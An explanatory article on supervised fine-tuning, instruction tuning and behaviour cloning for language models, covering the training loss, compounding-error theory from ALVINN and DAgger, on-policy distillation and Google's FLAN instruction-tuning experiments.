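# Supervised fine-tuning, instruction tuning and behaviour cloning: teaching language models from examples

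## What the three names mean and how the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on examples of the behaviour its developers want. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training, and SFT is usually the first step. Developers collect demonstrations, typically prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Many writers use "instruction tuning" and "behaviour cloning" as synonyms for SFT, but the three terms have different origins, and each covers some cases that the others don't.

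### Why a base model needs examples

A base model may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a model that reads "What is the capital of France?" and goes on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes such failures partly to the training of its GPT-3 model, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

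These are reasonable predictions, since the internet contains many quizzes and worksheets. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes the habit to such lists of questions. Users of base models learned to work around it by writing the beginning of the document they wanted. "This is a 1000 word essay on..." works better than a request to write the essay, because an essay plausibly follows it.

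After training on many demonstrations in which an answer follows a question, the model gives answers a higher probability than further questions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) distinguishes learning that the prompt is a request to carry out from learning what a good response looks like. A model that has learned the first should not follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. To separate the two, the researchers trained models on responses alone, without instructions, and the models still followed instructions. So the base model must already have learned much of the link between a request and its answer.

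### The loss

Training needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to the demonstrations. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the less likely the token, the more it adds. Suppose a response has three tokens, and compare the model before and after some training:

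| Response token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| y₂ | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| y₃ | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Whole response | 0.09 | 2.408 | 0.285 | 1.255 |

The loss drops from about 2.41 to about 1.26. Since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, this drop corresponds to a rise in the probability of the whole response from 9 per cent to 28.5 per cent.

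Most of the drop comes from y₂ because the model gave it the lowest probability. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's score is p − 1, so the upward push on that score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 for the three tokens here. Training therefore changes the model most where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written, and changes little where they already agree. The push depends only on p, not on why the token was unlikely, so a better choice of word, a typing error and a fact that was absent from pretraining all get the same push if they start from the same probability.

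During training, the model conditions on the demonstrator's earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have written something else. When it generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens instead, which is why people have long worried about compounding errors.

The formula computes the loss only on the response, although the model could also be trained on the prompt. Leaving the prompt out of the loss is called masking the prompt. The usual argument for it, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model's job is to write answers, not users' questions, so a loss on the prompt wastes part of the training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that restricting the loss to response tokens improved performance significantly, and used the mask in all its imitation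 results.

Later tests suggest that masking is more a sensible default than a rule. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the demonstrations have short responses, giving the prompt a small weight (between 0.01 and 0.5, against 1 for the response) improves results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, testing 35 combinations of prompt and response weights on each of fifteen pairs of base model and dataset. The conventional setting was never the best on average, and the best setting beat it by a mean of 6.55 per cent.

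That figure makes the alternatives look better than they are, because the researchers picked the winner out of 35 settings after seeing the benchmark scores. The winner's margin was less than 5 per cent in nine of the fifteen pairings. The researchers also report that the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases when they took each benchmark separately. Zero was best in the other 32, but chance alone would have made it best in only about eleven, since just five of the 35 settings had a prompt weight of zero.

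### Three names for overlapping things

"Supervised fine-tuning" refers to the procedure of training a pretrained model on given prompts and responses to lower the loss above. The responses can contain anything. For example, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) includes a classification run in which the loss covers about two tokens per example, a label and an end-of-text marker. This counts as SFT even though the resulting model isn't an assistant.

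"Instruction tuning" refers to the kind of data used. Chatterjee and colleagues define it as fine-tuning on a diverse collection of tasks phrased as instructions, each with its expected output. The aim is a model that also follows instructions outside the collection. By this definition, all instruction tuning is SFT. Only a looser definition includes instruction tuning that isn't SFT, such as when Chatterjee and colleagues train on the prompts alone, without responses. In many cases the resulting model followed instructions better than the base model, and they raise the possibility of instruction tuning without written answers.

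The term "behaviour cloning" comes from control, the study of how to choose actions in a changing situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as turning imitation into ordinary supervised prediction. The learner gets recordings of an expert, each a sequence of situations and actions, and learns to predict the action from the situation without ever observing a reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The paper's experiments include a simulated walking body and the Atari game *BeamRider*, neither of which involves a language model.

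Behaviour cloning carries over to text if the situation is the prompt plus the response so far and the action is the next token, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes. The mathematics does not change. The "behavioral cloning" loss for a language model in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) is the token-by-token SFT loss, averaged over the dataset. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats behaviour cloning as the reinforcement-learning term for fine-tuning on demonstrations. Researchers tend to use the term when the model acts on something outside the conversation. For example, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used it for fine-tuning GPT-3 on a web-browsing task that people could also perform.

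All three names apply to the supervised fine-tuning stage in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that operates software through its graphical interface. Each training example is one step of a recorded task. The model receives the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and learns to reproduce a target response consisting of written reasoning and the action to take.

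| Example | SFT | Instruction tuning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model learns to attach a label to a text (*Locking Pretrained Weights*) | Yes | No | Only formally |
| A language model trains on instructions without responses (Chatterjee and colleagues) | No | Loosely | No |
| A network learns an Atari game from recorded play (Foster and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| A language model learns to operate software from instructions and recorded steps (*Xiaomi-GUI-0*) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

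The qualifier "only formally" is needed because a label is a sort of action, so a strict reader could call any SFT run behaviour cloning with a very short sequence of actions. The name is useful when there is a course of action to copy, because it draws attention to who the demonstrator was, how good they were, and what the policy does in situations the demonstrator never faced.

On the strict reading, pretraining is also behaviour cloning, because the model learns to predict the next token of text that somebody wrote, with no reward. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Foster and colleagues treat imitation learning as a framework for studying this kind of language modelling in general. GPT-3's list of requests was a decent imitation of somebody writing a worksheet. SFT uses the same method as pretraining, but with a narrower choice of demonstrators.

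### What a training run involves

A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, so developers use a chat template to mark who wrote what. The template gives each message a role, usually "system" for standing instructions from the developer, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model, and wraps the message in special tokens that open and close the turn. To get a reply, the software adds the tokens that open an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. The model is still continuing text, as a base model does, but the template makes an assistant's answer the obvious continuation.

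Developers include the closing marker in the response when they compute the loss, so the model learns to stop. A small exercise that comes with RLHF Book shows how training changes a base model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers concisely and stops. In conversations with several turns, developers can compute the loss on every assistant turn or only on the last.

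An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Small datasets usually get more epochs. Chatterjee and colleagues used five for about 1,000 demonstrations, two for 52,000 and one for 150,000. SFT uses a lower learning rate (the size of each step) than pretraining. RLHF Book reports that the learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model, peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

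Gentle updates can appear to change the inside of a model a little or a lot, depending on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and compared its internal activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at 0.96 or above. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into separate, interpretable features, and the similarity fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder, which had learned its features from the model before fine-tuning. The Gemma model was also already instruction-tuned, so the result applies to further tuning, not to the step from base model to assistant.

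Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a large matrix W of the model's parameters and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. LoRA uses the same demonstrations and loss as full fine-tuning.

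SFT uses off-policy data, which is text that someone or something else produced. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, which makes the data on-policy, and a score for each attempt determines whether training makes it more or less likely. The score may come from an automatic check or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Suppose replies must be under 200 words, and four of the model's sixteen attempts comply and score 1 while the rest score 0. A common method subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each compliant attempt a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes SFT as the special case in which the text is fixed in advance and every token has a weight of +1, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid. If all sixteen attempts fail in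 RL, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and developers commonly use SFT to produce one.

### A current example

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline in unusual detail. The NVIDIA team started from a base model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and used SFT as the first stage of post-training. The demonstrations cover mathematics (including written proofs), programming, science, long documents, general conversation, instruction following, safety, tool use, software engineering and work in a computer terminal. The reported counts add up to more than 25 million demonstrations. General chat and mathematics are among the largest groups, with several million each. The safety set, which teaches the model to refuse unsafe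 requests, has about 4,000, or fewer than one in 5,000 of the total.

Other language models wrote most of the responses, many of them with a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For programming problems with test cases, the team kept only the responses whose code was correct. This filtering adds a score to SFT, but the score only determines which demonstrations to copy, and the loss treats all of those alike. The chat template can also turn off the reasoning by putting an empty thinking block at the start of the assistant's turn, which makes the model answer directly.

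The team packed the demonstrations into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and trained on all the domains together in a single stage. Performance peaked after roughly 1.5 epochs. The run took 33,000 updates with 64 packed sequences in each, or over half a trillion tokens if the sequences were nearly full.

Yang and colleagues then ran a series of RL stages, beginning with instructions that software can check and moving on to tool use, human preferences, long documents, programming and software engineering. Partway through these stages they added a round of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. Here the student wrote the responses and the teachers scored its tokens. The team wanted to recover abilities that had declined during the earlier RL, and they chose the strongest available version of their own model as the teacher in each domain.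 For mathematics, they used the version taken directly after SFT.

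## ALVINN: copying a driver, and whether errors build up

Engineers encountered compounding errors in the late 1980s, when they trained neural networks to steer a van. A small mistake can take the learner into a situation the demonstrator never faced, where another mistake is more likely. Most of the theory about this problem comes from robotics. How much it matters for language models depends on whether they can recover from mistakes and how closely they can match the demonstrator.

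### A van that learned to steer

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The network received a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 output units. Of these, 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last supplied the brightness input for the next image. The van followed the most active steering unit.

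Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving. Each picture was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network came within two units of the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time on new simulated roads. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

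The simulated pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, including those of a van that is off course. But they took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends had trouble with a sharp one. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), replaced the simulator with a person at the wheel. The new network was simpler, with 960 pixels, 5 hidden units and 30 steering units, or just under 5,000 connections. It learned by behaviour cloning, training on the current camera image and the person's steering direction as the person drove.

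A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of good driving never shows how to get back there. Pomerleau had already warned in 1988 that the network would need examples of recovery. He created them in software by shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to produce 14 extra pictures of the road as it would look from a van that had strayed. For each one, he adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement.

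Long straight stretches caused a different problem by making the network lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 pictures. Each new camera frame added 15 pictures (the original and its shifted copies), which replaced the ten that the network handled best and five chosen at random. The random removals cleared out pictures in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way, mistakes that the network could never learn to predict.

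Training took about five minutes at four miles per hour. Separate networks then drove the van on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they met a difficult intersection. Pomerleau reports no run without the shifted images, so it is unclear how badly the van would have done otherwise.

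Pomerleau calculated the corrective steering for those images rather than recording it from a driver. He could do this because a van's sideways position has a simple effect on both the view and the correct steering. There is no comparable formula for correcting an essay that has gone wrong halfway through.

### How errors could compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task lasts H steps, and the learner departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the demonstrator would also have reached. The demonstrations don't cover other situations, so in the worst case a learner that enters one never returns to those the demonstrator would have reached.

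In that case, a first departure at step t spoils that step and every later one, which makes H − t + 1 bad steps. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most ε. Adding up over all the steps gives

expected bad steps ≤ ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH².

If the learner instead recovers at once, each departure costs a single step, and the expected number of bad steps is εH.

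For a constant ε, the exact number for a learner that never recovers is also easy to find. The chance of being off course at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the sum of this over all steps is

H − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ]/ε.

With a horizon of 1,000 and a departure rate ε of 0.1 per cent, this comes to 1,000 − 999 × 0.6323, or about 368 bad steps, compared with 1 for a learner that recovers at once. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons with the same ε.

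| Horizon | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | Bound, εH(H + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 50,005 |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the number of bad steps by about 75, which is close to quadratic growth. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 24, because by then nearly every step is bad.

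The ability to recover can prevent more bad steps than greater accuracy. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that departs at the original rate but takes ten steps to get back has about ten bad steps, compared with about 48 for a learner that departs a tenth as often but never recovers.

In the worst case, errors do grow quadratically, as the bound allows. Foster and colleagues point out that Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem with only three possible situations where this happens. So if we know only ε, and nothing about recovery from mistakes, we can't guarantee a better bound in general.

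### DAgger: asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods in which the demonstrator is in control at first and the learned policy takes over gradually, across several episodes. They tried them on a 3D racing game and on *Mario Bros.* A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

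1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations that it reaches, including those that follow from its mistakes.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in testing.

With ALVINN, this would mean letting the van drift towards the verge and asking the driver how to steer from there. The dataset would then include pictures taken where the network's mistakes had actually put the van, whereas Pomerleau's fixed shifts were a guess at what those mistakes would be.

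Ross and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, this kind of training must produce a policy that performs well in the situations it brings about itself. The size of the benefit depends on how much one wrong action can cost. Let μ be the most that the total reward can fall if the learner takes one wrong action and the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Let n be the number of training episodes, and |Π| the number of policies that the learner can choose from. In the form that Foster and colleagues give, the shortfall in reward compared with the demonstrator is at most of the order of

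μH log|Π| / n.

When the demonstrator can undo any mistake within a few steps, μ is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon. When a mistake is permanent, such as driving the van into a ditch early on, μ can be as large as H and the shortfall again grows quadratically. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can say what they would have done in a situation someone else created, which is often expensive or impossible.

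### From steering to text

Language researchers use "exposure bias" to mean the mismatch between training a model on text it didn't write and having it generate from its own. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) used the equivalence between next-token training and behaviour cloning to apply the bounds to text, showing that a model's total error on its own text lies between εH and εH².

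They then measured the build-up of errors by having GPT-2, in a version with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from the first 50 tokens to a total length of up to 512. A copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the demonstrator. When GPT-2 always chose its most probable token, its total error was 61 per cent higher than it would have been without any build-up. It also got stuck, in one example repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade. With beam search, which looks for a continuation that is probable as a whole, the excess was 70 per cent. Sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities cut the excess to 39 per cent, and slightly flattening the probabilities before sampling cut it to 25 per cent.

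Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic, but the total error they measured at a length of 500 was at most 1.7 times the minimum, while the quadratic bound would allow 500 times. GPT-2 was therefore much closer to the learner that recovers at once than to the one that never does. They used the same network in every condition, so a good part of the excess came from how they picked tokens and not from the training. They acknowledge that He and colleagues had found in 2019 that language models can recover by themselves.

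A second result is more worrying for anyone who judges a model by its loss. The loss on human-written text correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997), but only weakly with the average error on the model's own text (0.40).

Some researchers have gone further and suspected a fundamental limit. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name the computer scientist Yann LeCun as one of them. In the usual argument, each token has the same chance ε of taking the response outside the set of acceptable answers, and the response can't return to that set. A response of H tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − ε)ᴴ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

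The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a fixed error rate and no recovery from errors. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake in a calculation and correct it, so a wrong token need not ruin the answer. Recent models' results are also hard to reconcile with a sizeable fixed ε. Yang and colleagues allowed Nemotron-Cascade 2 up to 118,000 tokens per response in training on programming problems, and the finished model solved 87.2 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. For a 20,000-token solution to succeed even half the time without any recovery, the error rate would have to be below one in 29,000 tokens. Either the model makes fatal errors that rarely, or it recovers from many of its errors. Because the model was also trained with RL, its results are evidence against a general limit on token-by-token generation, but weaker evidence about what imitation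 alone can achieve.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

Ross and Bagnell's argument takes ε as given and asks what follows. Foster and colleagues asked how often a learner will depart from the demonstrator after training on n complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Let R be the largest total reward that an attempt can earn, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The earlier analysis put the shortfall at the order of

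RH log(|Π|/δ) / n.

If the learner can earn up to one point per step, R equals H, and this is the familiar quadratic growth. For a deterministic demonstrator, meaning one who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that the shortfall is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The extra factor of H is gone, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon when each step can earn up to one point, and doesn't depend on the horizon when the whole attempt gets a single score.

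The proof treats each attempt as a whole instead of going step by step, as the older analysis did. Minimising the logarithmic loss means finding the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, which controls the chance that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in an attempt. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whether the demonstrator chooses the actions, as in training, or the learner does, as in use. An attempt with a disagreement can lose at most R, even if the learner never recovers.

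This is consistent with the 368 bad steps in the earlier example, because the theorem limits the chance of any departure during an attempt, and that limit doesn't rise with the horizon. If departures are equally likely at every step, the rate per step must be ten times lower when the horizon is ten times longer. At 10,000 steps and a rate of 0.01 per cent, a learner that never recovers has about 3,679 bad steps, ten times as many as before, whereas holding the rate at 0.1 per cent gave 9,001.

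The result needs several assumptions:

- The class of policies that the learner can represent contains the demonstrator's policy.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| itself grows with H and the quadratic growth comes back.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
- The demonstrator is deterministic.

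Human writers don't meet the last condition, since the same person may word an answer in many ways. Foster and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for demonstrators who choose partly at random. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes the other conditions hold.

| Demonstrator | Shortfall with one score of at most 1 per attempt | Shortfall with up to 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
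| Deterministic, earlier analysis | H/n | H²/n |
| Deterministic, new analysis | 1/n | H/n |
| Partly random, new analysis | 1/√n | H/√n |

If the demonstrator is partly random and points are given at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon. But people usually judge a language model's response as a whole, which puts SFT in the middle column. In that case the number needed doesn't depend on the horizon, even with a partly random demonstrator, although the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added than it would with a deterministic one.

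DAgger can't improve on these rates in general. Foster and colleagues constructed problems in which every method, including those that can question the demonstrator, does at least this badly. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the first action is very hard to predict, but the second can easily repair a wrong first one. A learner that only has recordings needs a great many, while DAgger needs a handful of episodes because it can learn the repair without learning to predict the first action.

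In their experiments, they recorded a trained neural network as the expert, then trained a second network with the same architecture from scratch to imitate it. Sharing the architecture guaranteed that the learner could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for the simulated walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*. The shortfall stayed roughly level for the walker and fell slightly for the game, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data. For the walker, the loss on held-out recordings also predicted performance well, whereas Arora and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2.

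The results for text were less clear. A small GPT-2-style model had to close a sequence of nested brackets of three kinds in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the number of brackets still to write. Foster and colleagues argue that the task itself gets harder, so the expert's policy becomes more complex as the horizon grows. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew with the horizon. That is only a rough measure of complexity, but the explanation is plausible, and it limits how useful the theorem is in practice, because long tasks are often harder as well as longer.

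### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

The most important assumption for language models is that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. A small model that copies a much larger one probably can't, and no model captures everything that produced the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption fails.

They measure the difference between two models by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole responses, which is zero when the two are identical. No training method can do better than the closest model in the class. The question is how much worse it does, so they define a factor C by

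distance of the trained model ≤ C × distance of the closest model + an error that vanishes with more data.

With the logarithmic loss, C grows at least in proportion to the length of the response. If the closest available model is at a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, for responses of 1,000 tokens the trained model can end up at a distance on the order of 1, where it has little in common with it. More demonstrations won't fix this, because training produces a different model even though the class contains a good one.

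One reason is that a model's loss is infinite if it gives probability zero to any token in the demonstrations, even a rare one, however good it is everywhere else. Training will then favour a model that gives every token some probability, even if it is worse overall. In the most extreme cases, C has no upper limit. Rohatgi and colleagues fixed these cases by smoothing the loss, which reduces C to roughly H.

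They also proved that no loss that is a sum over tokens can do better than this in the worst case, including the losses that online methods such as DAgger use. A known statistical method keeps C constant whatever the length, so the demonstrations contain enough information to do this. But the method requires solving a nested optimisation problem, which is impractical at any real scale. They showed that, for a simplified class of language models, a fast algorithm whose C grows much more slowly than a power of H would break a standard assumption in cryptography.

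These statements concern the worst case, and are little help in judging how often a real training run comes near it. They do suggest that we should expect trouble in long responses from a model too weak to match its demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues give training a small student model to copy a strong teacher as one example.

### On-policy distillation

DAgger requires the demonstrator to say what they would do in every situation the learner reaches. Human writers would have to take over thousands of flawed drafts mid-sentence. In on-policy distillation, another language model does this job instead. The student model writes a response, the teacher model scores each token, and training shifts the student towards the tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability. This takes little compute because the teacher can score every token in a single pass over the text.

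For the distillation round of Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues built on versions of the method from 2024 onwards. The score for each token is

a = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student wrote a token it had given a probability of 0.1, and the teacher gives that token 0.4. The score is log 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the student had given the token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −3.22, and training makes the token less likely, a case with no equivalent in SFT.

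Unlike the demonstrator in DAgger, who says what they would have done, the teacher here only rates what the student did, so a good token that the student never tries is not directly reinforced. Using versions of the student's own model as teachers lessened this problem, because teacher and student shared a vocabulary and a starting point after SFT, and so already tended to produce similar text.

Yang and colleagues used ArenaHard v2 to compare the method with RL from predicted human preferences. In this test, a language model judges answers to difficult requests and to creative writing prompts.

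| Training | Updates | Difficult requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL from preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL from preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched or beat RL with about a third of the updates. Each update probably also took less compute, since with the team's usual settings it used 512 responses in distillation and 2,048 in RL. Distillation was probably faster because the teacher gives separate feedback on every token, whereas RL gives one score to a whole response.

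However, the comparison leaves out the training that went into the teacher. The teacher for this kind of task was a version of the model that had already been through RL from preferences, so the 52 updates came on top of that RL. For a team that already has such a model, as this one did, distillation passes on its abilities with little further training, but the comparison doesn't show that a team could have skipped the RL.

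The gap was smaller on mathematics. The student started at 89.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a competition for school students. RL raised this to 91.0 per cent after 25 updates, while distillation raised it to 92.0 per cent within 30, matching the teacher. The distillation scores approach zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, so the student had little more to learn from this teacher.

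## FLAN: training on many tasks phrased as instructions

Like ALVINN, most fine-tuned language models until 2021 learned a single task. A developer who wanted to sort film reviews into positive and negative would fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled reviews, and the resulting model was of little use for anything else. Each new task meant fine-tuning the pretrained model again, and Bosma and Wei (2021) point out in *Introducing FLAN* that this takes a large number of training examples.

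A large base model such as GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning. It did best when the prompt gave a few worked examples before the real question (few-shot prompting), and often did much worse with none (zero-shot prompting). In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggest that a prompt without examples may not look enough like the text in pretraining. When they asked their own base model to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They wanted a model that could do a new task from an instruction alone, and they named the model they made FLAN (Finetuned Language Net).

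### Turning datasets into instructions

The Google team started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Writing new demonstrations for many tasks would have been expensive, so they reused 62 existing research datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. The clusters include translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another.

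For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. One item in CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, is a conversation in which somebody talks about riding an exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it". The model has to decide whether it follows that she enjoys it. Here is the item under two of the wordings that the paper gives for this kind of task:

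| | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | Nothing | Premise: |
| After the passage | Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"? | Hypothesis: she really enjoys it. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |
| Response to imitate | No | No |

Up to three of the ten templates turned the task around, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For classification tasks, the team also added a list of the permitted answers to the prompt. Without this list, a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying yes.

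Each training example used a randomly chosen template. Training took 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total. That is roughly one ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

### Holding out a whole cluster

Wei and colleagues counted a task as new to FLAN only if its whole cluster had been left out of training. Some earlier researchers had only required leaving out the test dataset, so a model could train on one inference dataset and be tested on another. To test inference, Wei and colleagues trained a model without the inference cluster. They also left out paraphrase detection, because two sentences are paraphrases when each follows from the other. FLAN is therefore a set of models, each trained without the cluster used to test it.

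FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. It also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given them. These counts use the template that did best on a separate set of labelled items, so they slightly favour FLAN. The table gives FLAN's average score over all templates for five of the datasets. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

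| Dataset | Base model, no examples | FLAN, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R3 (inference) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 42.9 | 64.1 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Winogrande (working out who is meant) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

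Comparing FLAN with its base model is more informative than comparing it with GPT-3, because GPT-3 also differs in its pretraining. The largest gain in the table is in translation, but the base model already scored 34.7 on the same test when its prompt contained five worked examples. So most of that gain came from an ability the model already had, and tuning let it use that ability without the examples.

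Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already resemble pretraining, such as finishing a sentence or passage, because an instruction adds almost nothing to them. On seven commonsense reasoning and coreference tests of this kind, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

### What the gains depended on

The team trained further models on one to seven clusters and tested them on three others. The average score rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10 per cent, but using more templates per dataset made hardly any difference. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports that Google later tuned its PaLM and T5 models on 1,836 tasks, and Google Research's *The Flan Collection* describes an enlarged public collection, "Flan 2022".

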